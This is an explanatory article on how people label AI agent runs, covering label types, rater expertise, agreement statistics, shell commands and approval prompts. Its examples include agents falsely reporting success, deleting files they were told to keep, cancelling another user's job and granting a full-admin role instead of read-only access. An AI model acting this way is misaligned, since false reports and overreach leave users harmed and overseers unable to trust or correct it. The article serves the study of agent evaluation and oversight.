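# Who can judge what an AI agent did, and what human labels of agent actions cost

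## What does a person label when they judge an AI agent, and who does the labelling?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system, to carry out a request over many steps. After each action, it reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops and reports back. The full record of one run, called a trajectory, contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, the actions and their results. Some researchers call it a trace, log or transcript. People who build or study agents collect trajectories and ask other people to judge them. They can use the trajectories and their human labels (a labelled set) to measure how well agents work, or to test a model judge, which is a language model that judges in place of a person.

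Software can score some runs without a person, usually with a script that compares the agent's answer with a stored one, but such scripts are rigid. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of agents working in a web browser and compared human verdicts on them with those of the scripts that came with the tasks. The scripts marked as successful only 55.9% of the runs that the human raters counted as successes. One script required the exact words "Acadia National Park" and would fail an agent that gave the park's name inside a full sentence.

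### One run and four kinds of label

An invented run of six steps is enough to show what there is to judge.

1. An office manager asks an agent to find this year's mileage rate in the firm's documents, enter it in the rates file and rebuild the March expense report. The January and February reports, she adds, must stay as they are.
2. The agent searches the documents for "car" and gets the parking rules.
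3. It searches for "mileage rate" and gets two memos, last year's (40 cents per kilometre) and this year's (45 cents). It takes the figure from last year's.
4. It enters 40 cents in the rates file.
5. It runs a command that empties the reports folder and then builds the March report there.
6. It tells the manager that the March report is ready and uses this year's rate.

Lù and colleagues write a trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is what the agent observed, each r its stated reason and each a its action. The list of two memos is one such observation. Their raters saw less than the full record: the goal, the reasons, the actions and a screenshot for each observation. When the screenshot was not enough, they could open the website or a text version of the page's structure.

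An outcome label is one verdict on the whole trajectory. The label for the mileage run is "failure", because the March report uses the wrong rate. The agent's final message is poor evidence for this label, because it reports success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A careful reader could catch the mileage error from the record alone, because both memos appear in the search result. If the record lacks such evidence, the rater has to open the file, database or web page that the agent was supposed to change.

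A step label is a verdict on one action. Step 3 is mistaken and step 6 is false. Step 2 was useless but harmless, so if the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", it fits neither well. Step 4 is also hard to label because the agent accurately copied a number it should not have chosen, and two sensible raters could disagree about whether that is a second mistake or the same one. Annotators may also have to give much more than a verdict. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), for example, they gave each faulty step a category, the evidence and a level of impact.

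Step labels and outcome labels can conflict. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which several agents together answer a trivia question correctly, so the outcome label would be "success". But the agents waste eight search cycles along the way, and one of them confirms a fact that its own reasoning contradicts. A rater has to read every step to find these problems. The 1,794 command-line runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain more than 63,000 steps, so labelling every step would take about 35 verdicts per run instead of the one needed for an outcome label.

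A label can also mark where a failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistaken action that, if replaced with a correct one, would turn the failure into a success. This assumes that everything before the action stays the same and everything after it changes as needed to be correct. A run may contain several decisive errors, and the label goes to the earliest.

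In the mileage run, correcting either step 3 or step 4 gives the right report, so the label goes to step 3, the earlier one. But if a rater thinks that searching for "car" in step 2 was already a mistake, step 2 becomes the decisive error, because the run also succeeds with a proper search and correct later steps. Since the definition assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right, nearly any early action that a rater calls a mistake will qualify. The label therefore depends a good deal on what the rater counts as a mistake, even though the formula looks exact.

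The reading is demanding too. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an agent finds no answer on the web, the annotator has to visit the same websites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent overlooked it. Raters in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), who looked for the root cause of failures in long runs, agreed on which role in the system was at fault in 66.1% of 310 paired readings. They agreed on the exact step in 40.3%, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure instead of looking for a single one. In the mileage run, that would mean steps 3 and 4, and perhaps 5. These labels are not interchangeable with decisive-error labels, though both are called failure attribution.

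The last kind of label records a breach of a written rule or a harmful side effect. Step 5 is both, because the manager had said to leave the older reports alone and the command deleted them. This needs a separate label because, if the agent had picked the right memo, the March report would be correct but the other two would still be gone. Lù and colleagues therefore asked their raters about side effects separately from success. Raters flag an agent that buys several irrelevant products alongside the right one, whether or not it completed the task.

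To label a breach, the rater needs the text of the rule and has to decide whether the action falls under it. To label harm, the rater has to find out what changed in the world, which the record may not show reliably. In the mileage run, the only sign of the deletion is the wording of the command. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, sets out a labelling protocol that addresses this problem. Two experts independently quote the message or tool event behind each label. They also inspect the final state and a replay of the run to record whether the tools actually carried out the damage.

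### Who the raters are

Anthropic lists crowdsourced judgement and review by subject-matter experts among the ways humans grade agents. Crowd raters are generalists, who label from instructions and everyday knowledge. A generalist could label the outcome of the mileage run by opening a memo and comparing two numbers. Labelling step 5 is harder because the rater must know what the command does.

A second pool consists of annotators whom the project trains itself. *LongRCA Bench* used 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. They first worked through 100 trajectories in a trial, which the team used to refine how the students navigated long records, searched for the root cause and recorded evidence. Such training teaches the labelling scheme but not subjects like accounting or system administration, and these students already knew computing.

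Domain experts are people with training or a job in the field the agent worked in. They often ask questions that others wouldn't think to ask. An accountant looking at the mileage run might ask when the new rate starts, because if the memo took effect in mid-March, a report that uses 45 cents throughout is also wrong.

Many papers call their labellers "experts" or "expert annotators", but the term has no fixed meaning. Zhang and colleagues used three "human experts in AI agent". Lù and colleagues used six experts who knew the tasks from their own research on web agents, although some tasks were office work in IT support, human resources and customer management. The three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had each spent at least a year building and debugging multi-agent systems. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* uses the first person when it describes reading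 the trajectories ("we then read through"), which suggests that the researchers did the labelling themselves. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which studies agents in industrial workflows, drew its reviewers from academic and industrial research settings.

Most of these people are experts on agents, which may be the right expertise for finding the step where a software agent went wrong. It does not make them experts in the agent's task, but a reader who sees a set of human-resources tasks described as "expert-labelled" could easily assume it does. Occasionally the annotator is a language model. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a separate instance of the language model Claude annotated each of 96 trajectories.

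### How often raters agree

Few trajectories come with a known right answer to hold a label against, so researchers usually measure whether independent raters give the same label. This is inter-annotator agreement. The plain percentage misleads when one label is much more common than the other, as "no breach" tends to be. Suppose two raters read the same 100 trajectories and say of each whether the agent broke a rule:

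| | Rater B: breach | Rater B: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: breach | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: no breach | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them answers "no breach" nine times in ten. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on "no breach" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the runs and on "breach" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 0.82 in all. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

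κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa here fits the table, where at least one rater saw a breach in 15 runs but both saw one in only 5. If each rater had instead given each label to half the runs, and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

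Some sets of labels come with only the raw percentage of agreement. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's runs on one group of tasks, and the two annotators agreed on whether the agent succeeded in 89.3% of cases. Their experts counted 42.3% of that agent's test runs on those tasks as successes. If both annotators said "success" at about that rate, they would agree by chance 51% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.78. The same raw percentage would be much weaker evidence of reliable labels for side effects, which are much rarer, because chance agreement would be higher.

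Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and ordered scales. Agreement depends on the material as well as the raters. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three annotators marked the critical error in each run, Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for customer-service conversations and 0.67 for longer runs full of code. Agreement also depends on when researchers measure it. Before they conferred, the annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reached an alpha of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They were unanimous afterwards only because their procedure kept each label open until everyone agreed.

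None of these statistics can show that a label is right, because two raters can share a mistake. If both read only the agent's closing message, they will agree on every run, giving a kappa of 1, and both be wrong wherever the agent misreports its work. Starting from the same draft can have a similar but weaker effect. For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels independently, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Some of that agreement may have come from the draft. *TRAJDEBUG* gauges this influence by reporting how often the raters' final label matched a model's proposal, though a match could also mean that the model was right.

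The human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* did not see the model judge's verdicts, so the verdicts could not influence their labels. Agreement between person and model was moderate to substantial for some types of error, but only slight for errors of reference and logic. *Beyond Final Answers* concludes that the subtlest types need human expertise. That may well be true, but we can't tell from a low kappa between one person and one model which of them was wrong.

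### Labelling a run and validating a task

The task itself can also cause low agreement. Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed it. Checking for this is called task validation, and it is a different job from labelling a trajectory. The validator reads the request and the automatic tests, perhaps before any agent has run, and judges whether the problem is well posed and the tests are fair. For the mileage task, the validator would check whether the manager's request makes clear which memo applies, and whether a test that looks for "0.45" would reject a report that says "45 cents".

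In the best-known campaign of this kind, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 coding tasks but did not judge any agent's work. The campaign is also a real example of raters making the same mistake. A task stayed in the final set only if none of its three reviewers had found a serious flaw, yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that engineers later re-examined. Those 138 were tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower.

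Published figures for the cost of human review often cover the review of tasks, and are easily misquoted as the cost of labelling trajectories. A validated task can be reused for every later agent, but each new run needs its own label. Lù and colleagues had 1,302 trajectories to read from only four models and 351 tasks.

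## When can a rater without special training judge an agent's behaviour?

Every new run needs its own label, so it matters whether an ordinary person can give one. A rater without special training should be able to judge a run if four conditions hold: the goal is stated in everyday terms, the end state is visible, a written rule decides doubtful cases, and the record includes every effect of the agent's actions. The mileage run meets all four conditions for the wrong rate, but fails the last one for the deleted reports.

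The evidence for these conditions is indirect. Four recent studies had people label agent runs or customer conversations, but each used different raters and material, and none varied the conditions one at a time. The studies do show how often raters agreed and which runs led to mistakes.

### Everyday tasks on a phone

Phone tasks are probably the ones that a rater without special training can judge best. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents operating Android phones. The 289 tasks came from six existing benchmarks (sets of test tasks) and involved 68 apps. Typical requests were to find the nearest parking lot or to create a folder with a given name. Nine graduate students, all experienced Android users, labelled the runs as successes or failures. The paper calls their labels "human expert annotations", but the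 relevant expertise was experience with Android, which many people who have never studied computing also have.

The students could watch a video of the run, look at the screen before and after each action, and read the agent's reasoning. Two to four students labelled each run independently, and on average two raters agreed 88.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels are almost evenly split, with 492 successes and 439 failures, so two raters would agree by chance about half the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.77. That is about the same as the 0.78 estimated earlier for Lù and colleagues, whose raters did research on web agents. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the two groups are equally good, but agreement was not visibly worse among the students, who were phone users without a specialism.

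One of the six benchmarks, AndroidWorld, comes with scripts that inspect the phone's state after each run, so the human labels can be checked against the scripts' results. The two agreed on 94.6% of the 205 AndroidWorld runs. For the other 11 or so, either the script or the human label could be wrong. This is still fairly strong evidence that people with ordinary phone skills can label outcomes, at least for tasks simple enough to check with a script.

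Wang and colleagues' findings about difficult tasks concern model judges, not the students. They tried six judging methods with five language models each, and accuracy against the human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. They then examined runs that at least four of five methods misjudged. These examples are still useful for thinking about human raters because most of them fail to meet one of the four conditions.

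One request, "Start chatting in message," uses ordinary words but has two readings. The benchmark counts the task as done once the agent has opened a new conversation, while the judges required it to send something. A person could easily make the same mistake. So a goal stated in everyday terms also needs a single meaning, or the rater needs to know which meaning the task's designer chose.

In other examples, the screenshots don't show the end state. One agent added several songs to a music player's queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot shows the songs there. Another agent, using the note-taking app Markor, typed the right text under the right file name but didn't save the note. The note looks finished on screen, but the file does not exist. Someone who uses Markor might recognise an unsaved draft, but someone new to the app would probably pass the run. A rater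 can lack this knowledge of the app without realising it.

Sometimes the evidence is visible but easy to overlook. One agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, so judges that relied on the last image marked the run as a failure. A human rater who skipped to the end of the video would make the same mistake. In the parking task, the judges accepted any parking lot from the search results without checking that it was the nearest. A rater without training can check this if the distances appear on the screen and they remember to compare them.

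### Web tasks and their side effects

The 1,302 web runs that Lù and colleagues collected cover a wider range of work, from shopping, maps and a discussion forum to office tasks in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage internal work. Raters labelled each run for success, side effects and whether the agent kept repeating actions without making progress, which gave 3,906 yes-or-no labels.

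The six raters discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed on a label. Their 89.3% agreement comes from one agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark that supplies 100 of the tasks in this set. Those tasks use copies of a shop and its administration pages, a forum, a map, an encyclopedia and a site for software projects. The figure is decent evidence that people can agree on whether a fairly ordinary web task succeeded. It does not cover the labels for side effects and repetition, or the ServiceNow office tasks, where a generalist would be most likely to struggle.

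The researchers compared the human verdicts on success with verdicts from the benchmarks' own scripts and 12 model judges. The table shows the share of test runs that each source counted as successful, with GPT-4o as the model judge.

| Agent | Human raters | GPT-4o judge | Scripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
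| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

Overall, the model judge overestimated every agent's success rate, while the scripts underestimated success. The scripts also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the human raters placed GPT-4o well ahead. No model judge reached 70% precision, the share of the runs it passed that the humans also passed. The scripts had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they missed many real successes, as the Acadia example showed. On AndroidWorld, the scripts' results mostly matched the human judgements, probably because those scripts inspect the device, whereas some of the web scripts compare the wording of an answer with a stored text.

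Side effects were much harder for the model judges. The published percentages imply that the human raters flagged side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or about 6.5%. GPT-4o, given a text version of the final page, caught 92% of these runs, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than three quarters of all runs. Its precision was much higher for repetition, at 80.4%, but repetition was also much more common, which makes high precision easier to reach.

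The question itself may be part of the problem. Raters are asked about unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects", so they have to predict a consequence as well as notice an action. The prediction is easy when an agent has filled a shopping cart with irrelevant products. But when an agent changes a field in a company's IT system, a generalist may see the new value in the screenshot and still not know which other records or people depend on it. The fourth condition is therefore stricter than it first appears, because the record can show an action without showing its effects.

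### What a written policy can settle

Customer service looks suitable for raters without special training because companies write down what their agents may do. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used such policies to produce test material for model judges. They had an agent handle the same airline, banking, retail or telecom task twice, with hidden instructions to do better on one attempt than on the other, so they knew which run was supposed to be better. They then asked people to compare 150 of these pairs of runs.

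In each comparison, the rater judged two runs on a single criterion: friendliness, clarity of communication or task resolution. The rater saw the criterion's definition, the company's policy, a list of the agent's tools and both runs, then had to choose the better run, with no ties allowed, and say how confident they were. The rationale is that people find it easier to compare two things than to use an absolute scale consistently.

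Under the definition of task resolution, a correct refusal counts as resolving the problem, while quietly granting a forbidden request does not. An invented example shows how this rule applies. Suppose a shop accepts returns for any reason within 30 days of delivery. It accepts faulty goods for a year, unless the customer damaged them through misuse. A customer wants to return a kettle because she has changed her mind. The order record shows delivery on 1 March, and she writes on 11 April. The agent looks up the order, explains that 41 days have passed and refuses the refund.

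A rater needs only the policy and a calendar to label this run a success with no breach. A sympathetic rater who didn't have the rule about refusals might well call the run a failure, because the customer did not get what she asked for.

In a second version of the case, the only difference is that the kettle leaks, and the leak began after she descaled it with vinegar. The agent refuses again, saying this was misuse. The 30-day limit no longer decides the case, and the policy does not define misuse, so the rater has to know whether vinegar could damage this kind of kettle, or how the shop has treated similar claims. Someone who runs the returns desk could probably answer at once, but two careful generalists could read the whole record and policy and still disagree.

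The human results in *PADMÉ* suggest that written criteria don't guarantee agreement between raters. The six raters were three software engineers and three computer science researchers, all colleagues of the research team and familiar with language-model agents. They were neither lay people nor customer-service professionals. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs of runs. All three members chose the same run in only 51% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 overall, 0.45 in one panel and 0.24 in the other.

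This is much lower than the agreement on phone tasks, even though the question had a simpler form. Some of the difference probably comes from the pairs, because a rater who isn't allowed to call a tie has to guess when two runs are about equally good. The hidden instructions also didn't always have the intended effect. Two model judges filtered the pairs, leaving a final set of 1,000. Of these, 329 concerned task resolution, and automatic checks of the outcome gave both runs the same score in 271 of the 329. When both runs fail or both succeed, a rater has to find some other reason to prefer one.

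The results also depended on the criterion. Before any filtering, the majority of a panel picked the run that was meant to be better in 90% of the friendliness pairs, 68% of the task resolution pairs and 62% of the clarity pairs. Each criterion had only 50 pairs, but the gap between friendliness and the other two is too large to be due to chance. People seem to notice warmth readily. Whether a customer would find an explanation easy to follow is a vaguer question, even with a long definition.

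A written rule therefore helps most when it names something the rater can observe. In a study by Wang and colleagues, two raters sorted 30 of the model judges' mistakes into seven types, using written definitions that described concrete behaviour, such as completing only part of a task. They agreed on 29 of the 30. The sample is tiny, and the raters already knew whether each run had succeeded, which made the job easier than labelling from scratch. Still, the result fits the kettle example, where raters can settle the label from "within 30 days" but not from "misuse".

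Raters also have some sense of when they can't judge well. In Chang and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three panel members felt certain and 0.27 on the rest. Asking raters how confident they are takes little effort, and a project could use the answers to decide which runs need a more qualified reader. This would still miss cases where a rater is confident but wrong, such as passing a run that left a note unsaved.

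### Judging customers, and customers as judges

People agree more when all the evidence is in a conversation. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that plays the customer in chats with customer-service agents, and used human annotators to check it. The annotators judged real and simulated customers, so their results are not direct evidence about labelling an agent's actions. They are still a useful comparison, because most people can do what the task requires, which is to work out what somebody wants from what they write.

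In one check, three annotators labelled whether a customer's interest rose, fell or stayed the same at 449 points in 200 conversations. Any two of them agreed more than 90% of the time. In another, three trained annotators read 300 dialogues and described the customer's personality and initial aim, without seeing the descriptions a language model had already written. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.77, even though personality is an imprecise concept. The training presumably helped them apply the categories consistently, but they did not need it to recognise an impatient customer.

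In a third check, annotators tried to pick the real customer from two dialogues. They were right more than 98% of the time when the other customer was a general-purpose language model, but 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the finished simulator. The first result shows that the annotators were paying attention and could do the task when there was a difference to find.

High agreement of this kind doesn't carry over to judgements of the agent's side of the conversation. Raters can tell whether a customer sounds interested almost entirely from the text, but even a perceptive rater can't tell from the chat whether the agent issued a refund, because that has to be checked in a database.

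The same limit applies when users vote on an agent's work. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own question, voters can read both answers in full. But an agent may also have changed files, orders or settings that the voter never looks at. Users know better than any outside rater what they wanted, so their votes are good evidence of whether they were satisfied, but weaker evidence that the work was done properly. The office manager in the mileage example would probably vote for the agent right after reading its final message, then change her mind when she found the January report missing.

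Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how far a customer's choice can differ from other measures of quality. They ranked seven assistants by how often simulated customers left their contact details, as the merchants wanted. People who played the customers in 100 scenarios produced almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.955. But when a model judge scored the assistants' replies for accuracy, helpfulness, informativeness and empathy, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with the simulated customers' choices. With seven assistants, even a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for its replies, yet two other models persuaded more of the simulated customers to leave their details. Such choices measure persuasion, which may be what a merchant wants to know, but they would be a poor substitute for labels of whether the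 agent told the truth or followed the rules.

The friendliness results in *PADMÉ* suggest a related problem: if voters can judge an agent's manner more easily than whether it resolved the task, they may reward a pleasant agent for work that nobody checked when they vote on whole runs. Asking about one criterion at a time would make the result easier to interpret, but it would give voters no new information about what the agent did.

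### When the final message is misleading

Real agents also make false reports like the one at the end of the mileage run, even on simple tasks. Lù and colleagues describe a ServiceNow run in which the user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent said it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. The model judge accepted the statement and passed the run. In another case, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, stopped there and reported that it had found the cereal. The message was accurate, but the judge took it as proof of a purchase, as a hurried person might.

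The human raters marked both runs as failures. They had the screenshots, and a rater who looks at the list or the cart needs little expertise to spot either mistake. However, a generalist who reads a fluent summary may think there is no need to look.

Ignoring the final message would cause different mistakes. One user asked for the shortest driving time between an animal shelter and a park in Pittsburgh. The agent found the route, and the time was on the screen, but it reported that the task was impossible. The model judge also passed this run. The reply is only a claim about the end state when the user wants something bought, changed or sent, but this user wanted an answer, so the reply was itself the end state, and it was wrong.

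Wang and colleagues found that hiding the agent's reasoning from model judges did not make them more accurate. With three screenshots from each run, GPT-5-mini was right 87.1% of the time without the agent's reasoning and 88.8% with it. A Qwen model scored 83.8% either way. Hiding the reasoning might still reduce its influence on people, but it is probably safer to ask human raters to check the cart, filter or file before they read the agent's account of it. They can only do this if they know where the change should appear, which is easy for a shopping cart and much harder for a setting deep inside office software.

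## When do shell commands need someone who knows the system?

A shell command is a line of text that makes a computer do something, such as list a folder, delete a file or start a program. Agents that write software do much of their work through shell commands. *NL2Bash* (2018), a collection of commands paired with English descriptions, divides a command into a utility (the program to run), option flags that adjust it, and arguments such as file names. In `rm -r reports`, the utility `rm` deletes, the flag `-r` makes it delete a folder and everything inside, and the argument `reports` names the folder.

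A generalist can look up `rm` in a minute, but other commands are harder to decipher, and *NL2Bash* notes that describing some of them takes annotators with more expertise. Even a rater who understands every word of a command may not know what it did, because the effect depends on the state of the system. For example, `rm -r reports` deletes the folder of that name in the shell's current directory, which could hold a few test files or the firm's accounts. The effect also depends on the account's privileges, the values of variables, and what is already on the disk.

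### One command, two results

Programmers often delete old files before rebuilding a program. An agent might do this with `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, which the computer handles in three steps.

1. The shell replaces `$BUILD_DIR` with the value of the variable of that name. If the value is `/srv/shop/build`, the argument becomes `/srv/shop/build/*`.
2. The shell replaces the star with the names of everything in that folder, except hidden files.
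3. `rm` receives the list of names and deletes each item. The added `f` in the flags stops it from asking for confirmation.

If the variable is empty, step 1 leaves only `/*`. On Linux, `/` is the top of the file system, so step 2 lists the folders that hold the programs, the settings and everybody's files. The usual Linux version of `rm` has a safeguard against deleting `/` itself, but it doesn't apply here because `rm` receives the list of folders instead of `/`. The command would delete the user's own files and any others the account has permission to delete. If it runs as root, the administrator's account, it would delete nearly everything.

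Suppose a user asks an agent for a clean build of an online shop's website. The record shows that the agent set `BUILD_DIR` to `/srv/shop/build`, ran the command, which printed nothing, and then built the site. All the tests passed.

A generalist who has looked up `rm` can tell that the agent deleted something and that the build worked afterwards. That is probably enough to label the outcome a "success", but it isn't enough to judge whether the deletion was safe.

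A developer would check whether the variable still had its value when the command ran, because some agent systems start a new shell for every command and lose values set in earlier steps. The lack of error messages suggests that it did. An attempt to delete every top-level folder would normally produce many errors, because Linux protects some of the folders' contents even from root. If the agent had added `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, their absence would not be evidence. The developer might also call the step careless, since `${BUILD_DIR:?}` would have stopped the command if the variable was empty.

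The system's administrator may also know that the web server delivers its pages straight from `/srv/shop/build`, so customers saw errors until the new build was ready. This isn't in the record, and an equally experienced administrator from another firm would miss it too. That makes it hard to hire raters, because the label depends on knowing this particular machine, and no job title guarantees that knowledge.

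Annotators can label most benchmark runs without already knowing the system. The agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and no customers, which an annotator can open and inspect. Labels from these runs may therefore be easier to get right than labels for the same commands on a company's live systems.

### Which commands need the most knowledge?

The example suggests sorting commands by how much a rater has to know that the record doesn't show.

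| Kind of command | Example | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plain read | Print the contents of a file | What the utility does, and whether the file holds secrets |
| Reversible local change | Edit a file in the project folder | Whether an earlier version survives |
| Change to a shared system | Send code to a shared repository | Who else uses it, and who may see it |
| Change to permissions or credentials | Give an account a new role | What the role will allow somebody to do later |

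This is a hypothesis about raters, and its evidence comes from people who sorted commands for another purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent may read and search files without a check. It may also edit files inside the project, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets people review those edits. A model checks shell commands and most other actions for danger.

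Software practitioners make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion, and 56.1% would never let an agent act as root. These answers measure how much damage people fear, not how hard a command is to judge. For example, deleting the whole disk is very dangerous, but a rater who sees it happen needs little training to label it.

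Some commands also don't fit their row well. Printing a file of passwords is a simple read, but it also copies the passwords into the record and usually sends them to the company that runs the model. `git reset --hard` restores a project's files to their last committed version, which destroys work only if somebody has changed them since. `chmod +x build.sh` changes a permission, but only to let a script run, and any developer could label it.

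The lower rows look more convincing in the incidents Anthropic describes. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. To catch that from the record, a rater has to know what the role includes, because granting it has no visible effect until somebody uses it.

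A proper test of this ordering would give generalists, developers and the people who run a system the same commands from all four rows, then compare their labels with what the commands did. If the ordering is right, generalists should fall further behind the other two groups with each row. If they do worst on long or cryptic commands, whichever row those are in, then syntax is the main obstacle and the ordering is wrong.

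### Tracing a failed test back to its cause

In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers did all the annotation themselves, labelling whole runs of commands. The runs came from agents that repaired software or carried out long tasks in a terminal, the window where people type shell commands. After filtering, 3,326 runs remained.

Each annotator took a set of tasks and read all 15 runs of every task, with a reference solution and access to the environment where the agent had worked. Having one person read every run of a task saves effort because the annotator has to understand the task only once, but a misunderstanding of the task could affect 15 sets of labels.

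Annotators assigned every step to one of five stages, such as installing dependencies (other software that the program needs) or changing the code. In successful runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later undid. In failed runs, they traced the error back from the failing test to the step that produced it, then to the earlier decision that led to that step. They continued until they found no earlier error or reached a cause outside the agent's decisions. They marked the earliest decision that set off the failure as the "error-critical step".

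Suppose an agent creates a separate copy of Python for a project at step 5. At step 12 it installs a module called `yaml` in the other copy by mistake, and the computer prints "Successfully installed". A final test at step 20 then fails because Python can't find `yaml`. The annotator has to trace the failure back to step 12, which is the error-critical step because creating the separate copy was sensible. A generalist could easily follow this explanation but would be unlikely to come up with it, because step 12 reported success. Such a delay between error and failure is typical. In *Failure as a Process*, the decisive error came by step 7 in half of the failed runs, but half showed no outward sign of failure until about step 16.

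If an installation failed because the network was down, annotators could mark the step as incorrect only if the agent had chosen an avoidable path. To check, they had to enter the environment and know what else the agent could have tried. They marked ambiguous steps, such as a partly correct code change, as incorrect by default. This default makes labels more consistent but doesn't make the doubtful ones more accurate.

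A second annotator independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and Cohen's kappa for the error-critical step was 0.73. Two people choosing from dozens of steps would rarely pick the same one by chance, so the two annotators probably agreed on roughly three runs in four. This is well above the students' agreement on the exact step in *LongRCA Bench*, but the difference can't be attributed to skill at reading commands, because the runs were different and Li and colleagues had the reference solution and had written the scheme they were applying. They also acknowledge that labels such as "incorrect" still depend on interpretation, especially in long runs. No generalists labelled the same runs, so the kappa can't show how much of the expertise was necessary.

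### What do approval prompts reveal?

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command, so they generate a vast number of human decisions about single commands. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests, and later reported 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't just agree to whatever it proposes.

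If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect judge would approve 97% of them, so an approval rate alone isn't evidence of poor judgement. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, a study has to include some deliberately.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding study in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with that of a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The company's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed six that the testers caught. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

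The decline is more likely due to attention than to knowledge, because people don't forget what a command does in an afternoon. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest. Even the 17% is hard to interpret. The testers knew they were in a test environment and that none of their own files were at risk, so a developer who understood the command perfectly might have clicked "approve" to get on with the job. Anthropic also ran the study to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. The result is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but we can't infer much from it about whether they could recognise one if they were paid to check.

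Surveys also suggest that habit strongly influences approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

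New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so more often, so by this crude measure they don't approve more cautiously. But Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of judging each command in advance, or they may give their agents harder work, which goes wrong more often.

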